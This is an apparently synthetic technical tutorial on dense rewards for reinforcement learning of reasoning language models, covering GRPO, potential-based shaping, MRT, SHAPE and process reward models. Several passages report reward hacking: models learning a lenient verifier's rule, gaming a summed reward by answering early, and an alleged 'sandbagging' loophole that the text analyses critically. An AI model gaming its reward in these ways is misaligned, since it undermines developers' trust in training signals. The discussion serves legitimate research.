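# Dense rewards for training language models to reason: step rewards, entropy signals, length penalties and discounting

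## How models are trained on final answers, and what a dense reward adds

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model writes out long working, called the *reasoning chain*, before its final answer. The chain and the final answer together are the *response*. Much of the training that makes these chains useful is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

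In mathematics and programming, a response is usually scored only on its final answer. A program called a *verifier* checks the answer and returns one number for the whole response, the *outcome reward*, which is usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A *dense reward* is any reward or credit that differs between parts of the same response. For example, it might add reward for a line of algebra that makes the right answer more likely, or subtract a little for every token. Dense rewards are meant to make learning faster, but the model may learn to collect the extra reward instead of solving problems.

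Between 2022 and 2024, researchers produced dense signals by training separate models to score individual steps. These models learned first from labels that people wrote, and later from labels that a program produced by finishing the solution many times from each step and counting how often the answer was right. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that rewarding final answers was enough to train a strong reasoning model. Researchers then returned to dense signals, often adding them to DeepSeek's method. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 methods, from January 2024 to July 2026, for dividing the reward among the parts of a language model's output.

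### Sampling, checking, updating

DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero is a convenient example because its training was so simple. Each training step took 32 questions and sampled 16 responses to each. For a maths question, the verifier compared the final answer with a reference answer. For a programming question, it compiled the code and ran tests. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. The model was also rewarded for format, which meant putting its chain of thought between the right tags. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, although no part of the reward concerned length. *Tulu 3* (2024) had already given this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

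For each token in a sampled response, the training program computes a small change to the model's parameters that would make the token more probable at that position. It multiplies this change by a number called the *advantage*, adds up the results over all tokens and responses, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the sum. This makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

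The most common answer is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. ("Policy" is the standard word in reinforcement learning for the model's rule for choosing its next token.) GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

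where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation (std), a measure of how far they spread around that mean. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero.

If only the first of four responses in a group is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct response gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token of a response gets the same number, so if the correct response is 2,000 tokens long, all 2,000 get +1.73, including false starts and punctuation.

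The advantages depend on how rare success is. With two correct responses and two wrong ones, they are +1 and −1. When only one of eight is correct, that response gets about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. Bay and Yearick (2026) derived the resulting update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the update is the average direction that favours the correct responses minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 when one or three of four responses are correct, and zero when all are correct or all are wrong.

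GRPO replaced proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that in principle gives each token its own advantage. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict from each point in the response how much reward will follow. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for dropping PPO. The second network uses a lot of memory and computation, and its predictions are very hard to make on long chains, because a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote first. In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of maths problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, and it came close only after tuning. So GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage partly because a bad estimate of each token's contribution can be worse than none.

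Most recipes also restrain the update. GRPO clips it, so that one batch of samples can't move a token's probability too far. Many versions add a *KL penalty*, a charge for drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of the model, the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a sampled token to which the reference model gives probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the current model $\pi_\theta$, GRPO estimates it as

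$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.19. The program then multiplies the penalty by a small coefficient, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in R1-Zero. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps. Some later recipes omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) does so to give the model more room to explore.

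In PPO, the KL penalty is itself a dense reward, because PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token and trains the model to maximise the sum. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a longer response accumulates more of this penalty, so the penalty may unintentionally limit length. GRPO puts the penalty outside the reward, where it doesn't enter the advantage.

### Two things the outcome reward leaves out

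Suppose a response gets nine steps right and then drops a minus sign, so its final answer is wrong. Its reward is 0, and if some other responses in its group are correct, every one of its tokens gets a negative advantage. The update makes the correct steps less probable along with the error. Likewise, a muddled detour in a correct response is reinforced as much as the insight that led to the answer.

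Failed responses contain good material. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) took wrong responses from two small Qwen3 models and cut them off just before a passage where the model had been uncertain. They then had the model finish the response 64 times from each cut, and about 16% of the new endings reached the right answer. When they cut the same responses before passages where the model had been confident, the figure was 7% for one model and 3% for the other. So a wrong response can often still be recovered partway through, and the chance of recovery depends on where it is cut.

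The uniform advantage mostly adds noise, because its errors tend to average out over many samples. Say a model opens half its responses to a question with approach A, which leads to the right answer 60% of the time, and half with approach B, which does so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.4. Responses that open with A score 0.2 above that on average, and those that open with B score 0.2 below, so over enough samples the update favours A. But 40% of the A responses fail, and each failure makes the model less likely to choose A. This noise matters more in longer responses. According to Zhang, responses range from about 500 tokens on easy maths problems to more than 30,000 on hard competition problems.

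The other omission is harder to average away. If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model has generated perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens and the update gets nothing from them. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of such a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, this is 66%. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for very hard questions, the chance of a useful mixed group is only about $G \times p$. With $G = 8$, a question that the model solves once in a thousand tries therefore yields about one useful group in 125.

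Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with 64 logged attempts at each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 59% of the problems would give a silent group at a group size of 4, 44% at 8, and 17% at 64. These figures are for one fixed model on a collection not matched to its level, and a careful choice of questions would lower them. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. This keeps the updates useful, but it still spends compute on generating the discarded text, and the model still learns nothing from questions it always fails.

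A dense reward looks most attractive when every attempt in a group is wrong. One of the eight attempts may have got much further than the others, but the verifier gives all eight a zero.

### Steps, prefixes and what they are worth

The general problem of working out which parts of a response caused its outcome is *credit assignment*. Discussing it takes a few more terms.

A *step* is a contiguous piece of the chain that receives its own score. Language models don't mark their steps consistently, so each method needs a rule for where to cut. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that score single tokens, methods that merge neighbouring steps and one that cuts according to the model's confidence. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cuts at five fixed token positions. The choice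 matters because the number of steps affects the total reward if each step can earn a bonus.

A *prefix* is the question plus the part of the chain written so far. Its *value* is the probability that the current model reaches a correct answer from there. A program can estimate this by sampling several *continuations* from the prefix and calculating the fraction that end correctly. If the value is 0.5 before a step and 0.75 after it, the step has helped. If the next step lowers the value to 0.25, that step is probably where the chain went wrong. The value depends on the model as well as the prefix, so a sound but difficult approach has a low value for a model that can't finish it.

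The *return* from a given token is the sum of the rewards from that token onward. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number at or just below 1, can shrink rewards that arrive later:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With only an outcome reward and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the return is the same from every token, so GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a token 1,000 positions before a reward of 1 has a return of about 0.37.

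Finally, *policy entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, the entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, $H = 0.69$ (with natural logarithms). If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, $H = 0.33$, and if one token is certain, $H = 0$. The entropy describes the whole distribution before the draw, and is easily confused with the surprise of the token drawn, $-\log p_v$. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, the surprise is 0.11 if the likely token is drawn and 2.30 if the unlikely one is, while the entropy is 0.33 either way. Entropy takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the probabilities, but it does not show whether the model is right.

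### Three ways to make the signal dense

The most direct way to make the reward dense is to add reward to individual steps. These rewards can come from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step, or from estimates of value. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, a token's credit becomes $A + w$, where $A$ is the ordinary advantage and $w$ varies within the response. *DeepSeekMath* used a slightly different form, which normalised all the step scores in a group and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, +1.0 and −2.0, the tokens of the first step get −0.5, those of the second −1.0 and those of the third −2.0. The two good steps are still penalised, though less than the bad one, so a dense reward doesn't by itself confine the blame to the error.

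A more cautious method leaves the reward unchanged and redistributes the existing advantage over the tokens. Yeo and colleagues multiply the advantage by positive weights that average 1 within each response. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.58 and half its tokens get weight 1.5 and half 0.5, the tokens receive −0.87 or −0.29. The weights never change the sign, so no token in a wrong response gets a positive advantage. Redistribution can assign credit more precisely within a response, but it can't add a training signal to a silent group, where every advantage is zero, because zero times any weight is still zero.

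The remaining way is to change the total reward according to length. A per-token penalty amounts to a small negative reward at every token, though in practice a program usually subtracts the whole penalty at once. If four correct responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens lowers their rewards from 1 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The group now provides a training signal, but that signal only favors shorter responses, and the longest *correct* response gets a more negative advantage than the wrong ones in the earlier example. Halving the penalty leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation of the rewards halves too. In a group where every response is wrong, the same arithmetic gives the shortest one the highest advantage, which is one way that length penalties can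 drive a model into collapse, a lasting fall in accuracy.

### Does it still favour correct answers, and how can it be gamed?

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines reward shaping as changing the reward to speed up learning "without substantially altering the optimal policy". Any dense scheme should be checked against this condition, which is easy to violate. If a correct final answer earns 1 and each step earns a bonus of up to 0.3, a wrong response with five full-bonus steps earns 1.5, while a correct response with only one earns 1.3. Maximising this reward can then mean preferring the wrong response.

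The second question concerns *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. This condition is so strict that, across all possible policies, two rewards that rank behaviour differently can meet it only if one of them is constant. A dense reward therefore needs either a construction that provably leaves the ranking unchanged, or evidence from training that the model doesn't learn to exploit the difference.

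A model can earn more reward while getting worse at a task. In a later stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used a trained reward model for helpfulness, and the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps. It used no trained reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score outcomes or individual reasoning steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

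A model trained on outcome rewards can also learn the rule its verifier applies instead of the one the designers intended. Singh and colleagues used a verifier that looked for a boxed answer and, if there was none, accepted the last number in the response. Over training, the models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter verifier ended the drift without lowering accuracy, so the drift was harmless in this case.

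A tiny bonus can ensure that a correct response always outscores a wrong one, but under GRPO this protection holds only in groups that contain both. If all four responses in a group are wrong and only one gets a bonus of 0.01, added to the reward before normalisation, that response's advantage is +1.73 and the other three each get −0.58, the same as if it had been correct.

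## Rewarding progress toward a correct answer

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that can speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best. Several methods that reward progress inside the reasoning chain build on this guarantee, which addresses the worry that a model will collect bonuses instead of solving problems. But the guarantee holds only under conditions that common ways of training language models break.

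### Paying for the change

Give every prefix a number, its *potential* $\Phi$. Any function of the prefix will do, even a bad guess. When a step takes the model from prefix $s$ to prefix $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the task. For language models $\gamma$ is usually 1, so each step earns the change in potential. Call the bare question $s_0$ and the finished response $s_K$. Over the whole response, the extra rewards add up to

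$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel (the sum *telescopes*). The model can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the question. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every response to that question. Adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change how the responses rank.

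Müller and Kudenko (2026) state in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that when episodes have finite length, the only requirement on the potential is that it be zero at the end. They also note that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, which matters here because a model's chance of success from a given prefix changes as it learns.

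Suppose the potentials along a three-step response are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The step rewards are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.6, which add up to 0.7, the last potential minus the first. This doesn't yet meet the condition, because a response that ended at 0.4 would have received only 0.2. Setting the potential of the finished response to zero subtracts 0.9 at the end and brings the total to −0.2. With the outcome reward added, every response to the question scores 0.8 if its answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong.

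If the totals differ only by a constant, the benefit has to come from timing. The return from a step onward is now the outcome minus the potential at the start of that step. The bad step lowered the potential from 0.5 to 0.3, so its return is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 if the response succeeds and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 if it fails. Suppose the potential is the true value of the prefix, so that 30% of responses succeed after this step. The average return is then 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.2, which is exactly the change in potential. On average, the step is penalized by the amount it lowered the chance of success, with much less noise than under the outcome reward alone.

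A scheme could instead reward each step with the potential itself. The same three steps would then receive 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.7, and a fourth step that merely restated the conclusion would receive another 0.9, almost as much as a correct answer. When the reward is the change in potential, that fourth step receives nothing. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in reward functions that language models write for simple games, where bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer runs and delayed endings.

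*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared rewarding levels with rewarding changes, though with only two measurements per response. Its models answer questions about images and can run code, for example to crop a picture. During training, the model must answer once before the code runs and again after reasoning about the result, and a verifier scores both answers. When the reward was the *sum* of the two scores, the model learned to write its conclusion early, so that the first forced answer was already right. Its training accuracy rose fastest at first, then stalled and ended below that of plain GRPO. When the reward was the *difference*, an early correct answer raised both scores, so its effect cancelled out. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 72.0% with the difference and 67.5% with the sum.

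### Estimating the value of a prefix

The natural choice of potential is the value of the prefix, which a program can estimate by sampling continuations. Few simulated environments can be restarted partway through, but a language model can continue from any prefix after processing it again. The estimate is correct on average but quite noisy. With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, its standard error is about 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.24. A step that raises the value by 0.1 will therefore often appear to lower it, and its effect becomes clear only after averaging over many responses.

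*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) uses these estimates in PPO in place of the second network that normally predicts future reward. It splits each response into reasoning steps and samples nine continuations from each boundary. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. For the last step, the outcome reward replaces the value after. The model never trains on the continuations themselves. VinePPO assigns credit more precisely without changing the reward, so it can't introduce a new loophole.

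They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade school) and MATH (competition level), with settings tuned for ordinary PPO. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO for both models on both sets. Its updates took up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But the small model matched PPO's best accuracy with nine times fewer updates and in a third of the time, and the large one did so with 2.8 times fewer updates and in about two thirds of the time. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine. The later discussion of compute covers whether these savings hold on very long chains.

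Kazemnejad and colleagues measured near-exact values by sampling 256 continuations per prefix, then used them to test whether PPO's value network, which VinePPO replaces, could identify the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, the network did about as well as chance. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is the standard statistical check. A network can score well on that check by telling easy questions from hard ones, but this doesn't help it rank steps within one question. The PPO network's errors also grew toward the end of the response, while the sampled estimates became more accurate there because the model had less left to decide.

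Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps on MATH barely change the chance of success. The useful signal therefore comes from a few steps, so it makes sense to choose carefully where to divide the chain of reasoning. According to *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026), segment policy optimization (Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides the chain at tokens to which the model gave a low probability. It then samples continuations from those points and credits each segment with its gain in value.

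The model that writes the continuations can differ from the one being trained. Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress* (2025), measured each step's effect on the success of a separate *prover*. A prover that always succeeds or always fails gives every step a change of zero, so a useful prover has to succeed from some prefixes and fail from others. Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict the prover's success instead of sampling continuations during training. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, adopted the idea of progress under a prover but avoided the network, because such networks often introduce errors.

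### Meta reinforcement fine-tuning

Qu and colleagues first tested whether long chains of reasoning make steady progress. They took a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and divided its chains into *episodes*, stretches that end where the model writes something like "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each episode, they stopped the model and made it answer. In chains of six to ten episodes, accuracy rose with each episode. In chains of 41 to 45, it didn't rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping the model earlier and taking a majority vote over several answers often worked better than letting it continue. Long chains come mostly from hard questions, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. But the lack of steady progress within the long chains suggests that much of the extra text was wasted.

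Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning or MRT, adds a bonus for progress to the outcome reward. For an episode $z$ that follows a prefix $c$, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z; c) = J(\mu \mid z, c) - J(\mu \mid c),$$

where $J$ is the probability of a correct answer and $\mu$ is the prover. In their experiments, $\mu$ is the same model after an instruction that time is up. So MRT pays for a change in potential, but the potential is the accuracy of an *immediate* answer. This can differ a lot from the value of the prefix. A good plan with no calculation done yet may have a high value and an immediate-answer accuracy near zero, and then the plan earns nothing until a later episode carries it out.

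The first of two versions estimates the potential of each prefix with 20 forced answers, finds the point where accumulated progress peaks, and fine-tunes the model on chains that stop there and lead to a correct answer. Progress is the change in potential at each step, so the accumulated total peaks where forced answers are most accurate.

The reinforcement learning version starts from a partial chain with a random number of episodes. From there, half of the samples answer at once and half go on reasoning, and the program normalises all their rewards together. If one of four immediate answers is right and three of four longer ones are, the mean is 0.5, so each correct sample gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The samples that went on total +2. If all four immediate answers are right and three of the four longer ones are, each correct sample gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The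 samples that went on then total −1.5, so the update favours stopping.

The gains in accuracy were small. Over five maths benchmarks, DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning, went from 54.5% to 55.0% with GRPO and to 55.9% with MRT. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, went from 44.9% to 46.0% with GRPO and to 47.1% with MRT. MRT's improvement was two to three times GRPO's, as Qu and colleagues report, but the difference between the methods was about one percentage point. Outcome-only training also needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT for the same accuracy.

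### SHAPE: progress with a price on length

In April 2026 Ai and colleagues added a price on length to this kind of reward. Their method, SHAPE, cuts each chain where the model is unsure of its next token, into 8 segments for small models and 16 for a larger one. At each cut, the program makes the model answer several times in at most 16 tokens, and the fraction of correct answers is the potential. Segment $k$, which runs from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$, gets the credit

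$$A_k = R + \alpha\big(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big),$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward and $\alpha = 0.3$. (The program then shifts some of this credit toward tokens with high entropy, a technique that a later section covers.) The unusual part is the discount, which depends on the length $L_k$ of the segment:

$$\gamma_k = \max\!\Big(\gamma_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{L_k}{L_{\text{ref}}}(1-\gamma_{\min})\Big).$$

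When the floor $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.9, a very short segment has a discount near 1, a segment half the reference length $L_{\text{ref}}$ has a discount of 0.95, and any segment of length $L_{\text{ref}}$ or longer has a discount of 0.9.

Write $\Delta_k$ for the raw gain, $\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$. Ai and colleagues describe the extra reward as this gain minus a "tax" of $(1-\gamma_k)\Phi(s_k)$. That is an approximation. Exactly,

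$$\gamma_k\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k) = \gamma_k\Delta_k - (1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_k) = \Delta_k - (1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_{k+1}).$$

A long segment that raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.5 receives a reward of 0.25, and one that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 receives 0.21. If the potential stays at 0.9, a long segment receives −0.09, but if it stays at zero, the reward is zero regardless of the segment's length.

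That last case is a problem for one of their explanations. Models trained with GRPO produced a cluster of responses near the 32,000-token limit, probably loops on questions they couldn't solve, and the cluster almost disappeared under SHAPE. Ai and colleagues think the tax ended dead-end chains early, but the potential is zero at a dead end, so there is no tax there. If the tax did help with these questions, it was probably because the model learned to be brief on questions it could partly solve and then did the same on others.

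The main results are averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO: accuracy, tokens | MRT: accuracy, tokens | SHAPE: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

SHAPE scored 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score on a set of programming problems also rose from 19.1% to 22.3%, although the model was trained only on maths. In these runs, MRT beat GRPO in accuracy for only one of the three models, though it always shortened the responses.

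The comparison with a fixed discount is good evidence for making the discount depend on length. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024, a constant discount of 0.9 gave 36.5% accuracy with 6,955 tokens, while the full method gave 37.1% with 6,164. Results also varied with the discount's floor, from 37.6% with 6,340 tokens at 0.95 to 36.3% with 5,720 at 0.8. At 0.7, responses shrank to 4,580 tokens and performance collapsed, which Ai and colleagues attribute to the model cutting its reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

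Their proof that this collapse was "mathematically inevitable" doesn't hold up. A step that raises the potential earns a positive extra reward only if $\gamma_k > \Phi(s_k)/\Phi(s_{k+1})$. With eight forced answers per cut, the smallest rise to the top is from 7/8 to 1, so the discount must exceed 0.875. But a floor of 0.8 also breaks this rule, and it lowered accuracy by less than a point. The threshold also depends on the number of forced answers. With 16 it would be 15/16, or about 0.94, and their own floor of 0.9 would be too low. The extra reward is also only part of the credit. If the outcome reward is 1, the step from 7/8 to 1 in a correct response still gets about 0.95 at a discount of 0.7. The extra reward does turn negative for some steps that raise the potential, and this may well have contributed to the collapse, but it isn't enough by itself to predict when training fails.

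Ai and colleagues also argue that progress from a low potential is worth more than the same progress from a high one, but the difference they found may come partly from the measurement. They report that a unit of gain predicted final success with a slope of 0.65 when the starting potential was at most 0.25, and 0.55 when it was at least 0.5. If the potential were the true chance of success, both slopes would be exactly 1, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 adds as much to that chance as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Noise in the estimates flattens the slopes, and estimates from eight samples are noisiest around 0.5. They also removed sharp falls to zero from the low group only.

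### Does MRT reward a model for getting lost?

Ai and colleagues accuse MRT of encouraging "sandbagging": the model first wanders into a bad position, then collects a bonus for recovering. The charge rests on their formula for MRT's credit,

$$A_k = R + \alpha\,(R - \Phi(s_k)).$$

The potentials in this formula don't cancel over a response, contrary to the paper's claim. In the earlier example, the answer is correct and the potentials at the starts of the three steps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the terms $R - \Phi(s_k)$ are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, which sum to 2.0. If the potential had stayed at 0.5 instead of falling to 0.3, the sum would be 1.8. If these terms were rewards to be added up, the model would indeed get a larger total by taking a step that lowered the potential.

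The reward in the MRT paper is instead the change in potential, so the dip subtracts 0.2, the recovery adds it back, and the two paths receive the same total. In MRT's stated objective, the prefixes also come from the previous version of the model, so an episode gets credit only for the progress it makes itself. An episode that lowers the potential to set up a later recovery therefore loses reward and gets no credit for the recovery.

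Their formula, $R - \Phi(s_k)$, makes sense as the *return* of MRT's reward from step $k$ onward, if the final potential equals the outcome. It also resembles the reinforcement learning version of MRT, which compares final outcomes with answers forced at a shared prefix. But adding up returns counts later rewards several times, because each return already includes them. Used as an advantage, $R - \Phi(s_k)$ doesn't favour detours either. The bad step gets +0.5 in a successful response but −0.5 in a failed one, and failures are more common after a bad step.

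As evidence of sandbagging, Ai and colleagues plot how often the potential fell from one segment to the next during training. The rate declined steadily under SHAPE but was erratic under MRT, with spikes late in training. They interpret the spikes as deliberate gaming, but the plot can't show this.

Many of the drops would appear even if the potential did not change. If a segment leaves the potential at exactly 0.5, two independent sets of eight forced answers will show a fall 40% of the time, but if it stays at zero, they never will. The rate of drops therefore depends on how hard the questions are and how close the model is to solving them. SHAPE also directly penalizes every drop, so its training should lower the rate whether or not MRT has a loophole.

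Sandbagging should make drops before a recovery more common than in a run with only the outcome reward, and the detours should make responses longer. In the paper's own results, however, MRT's responses were 14% to 24% shorter than GRPO's for all three models.

The worry is more justified for TACO, where the first measurement comes partway through the response, after reasoning that the model controls. A wrong forced answer before the code runs, followed by a right one afterwards, produces the largest possible difference, and every token receives the resulting credit, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues argue convincingly that a model gains nothing by writing the answer too early, but their argument doesn't cover a model that withholds it. Measuring the first potential on the question alone would fix this, because no response can lower that value.

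### Where the guarantee stops

The most common violation is a nonzero final potential. This can be harmless. In MRT and SHAPE, the final potential is roughly the accuracy of the final answer, so what remains after the cancellation is close to a second copy of the outcome reward. A nonzero final potential becomes a problem when it measures something else.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the guarantee for exactly such a case. They train a second model to judge the quality of a chain, convert its judgement into a score $q$ between 0 and 1, and give each response the reward

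$$r = R\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q), \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

A wrong response gets 0 and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. The paper presents the quality bonus as a potential-based reward and concludes that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The derivation sets the potential to zero for the bare question and to the bonus for the finished response, so the bonus remains after the intermediate potentials cancel. But the guarantee that optimal policies don't change requires the final potential to be zero, which would eliminate the bonus. The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be right, which a prefix alone doesn't determine.

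The conclusion is also false, as a small example shows. Two correct responses with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3 earn 0.98 and 0.86, although the outcome reward scores them equally. Preferring the first can reduce accuracy. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time in the first style and 90% of the time in the second, the average rewards are 0.784 and 0.774, so training favours the less accurate style. No wrong response ever outscores a correct one, though, which is a weaker property but still a useful one.

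SHAPE deliberately gives up the guarantee. Its discount varies from segment to segment while the task itself has none, so the deductions from discounting don't cancel. Ai and colleagues instead prove that a correct response always receives a higher total reward than a wrong one if $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Their proof counts the outcome reward once per segment, which makes the result look easier to obtain than it is. If the outcome reward is counted once per response, the result still holds between responses to the same question at their settings, with a margin of at least 0.25 for 16 segments.

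SHAPE also departs from the theorem in a less visible way. The theorem concerns the sum of all later rewards, while SHAPE credits each segment only with its own change in potential. This would be fine if the potential were the true value, because the change in value is the right credit for a step, as in VinePPO. But forced answers measure only how often the model would be right if it answered immediately. Suppose the model has a shaky guess that is right 40% of the time and begins a check that casts doubt on it. The accuracy of immediate answers might fall to 30% while the chance of eventual success rises to 80%. SHAPE would then reduce the check's credit for casting doubt on the guess, even though that doubt is what makes the check useful.

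Normalisation can break the cancellation too. Suppose one response goes from 0.2 to 0.9 in three steps that earn +0.3, −0.2 and +0.6, and another makes the same progress in one step that earns +0.7. If the program normalises all the step rewards in the group together, as *DeepSeekMath* did, it first subtracts their mean, 0.35, from each. The first response now totals −0.35 and the second +0.35, because the first took more steps. When the mean is negative, subtracting it favours extra steps.

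Normalising whole responses avoids this, but then a reward that meets the theorem's conditions has no effect. It adds the same constant to every response to a question, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group mean. A group whose answers are all wrong therefore still provides no training signal. Qu and colleagues gave MRT's progress bonus at the end of the chain, where the intermediate terms have cancelled. Any gain MRT made over GRPO therefore probably came from its shared prefixes, which let the program compare stopping with continuing from the same point.

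## Scores from a second model, and how they are exploited

Measuring progress by sampling continuations or forcing early answers requires generating extra text at every point where the response is cut. A process reward model, usually a language model with a new output layer, avoids this by scoring every step of a response in a single pass. However, the model being trained can learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem.

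### How a process reward model learns to score

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people judge whether each step in solutions to maths problems was correct, and released the judgements as a dataset called PRM800K. A process reward model is a classifier trained on such labels to predict, from the question and the steps so far, whether the latest step is correct. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and first used it to choose among finished answers. When the model chose from 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH set, its choice was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer. The scores are therefore informative, at least for answers that were not optimised to score well.

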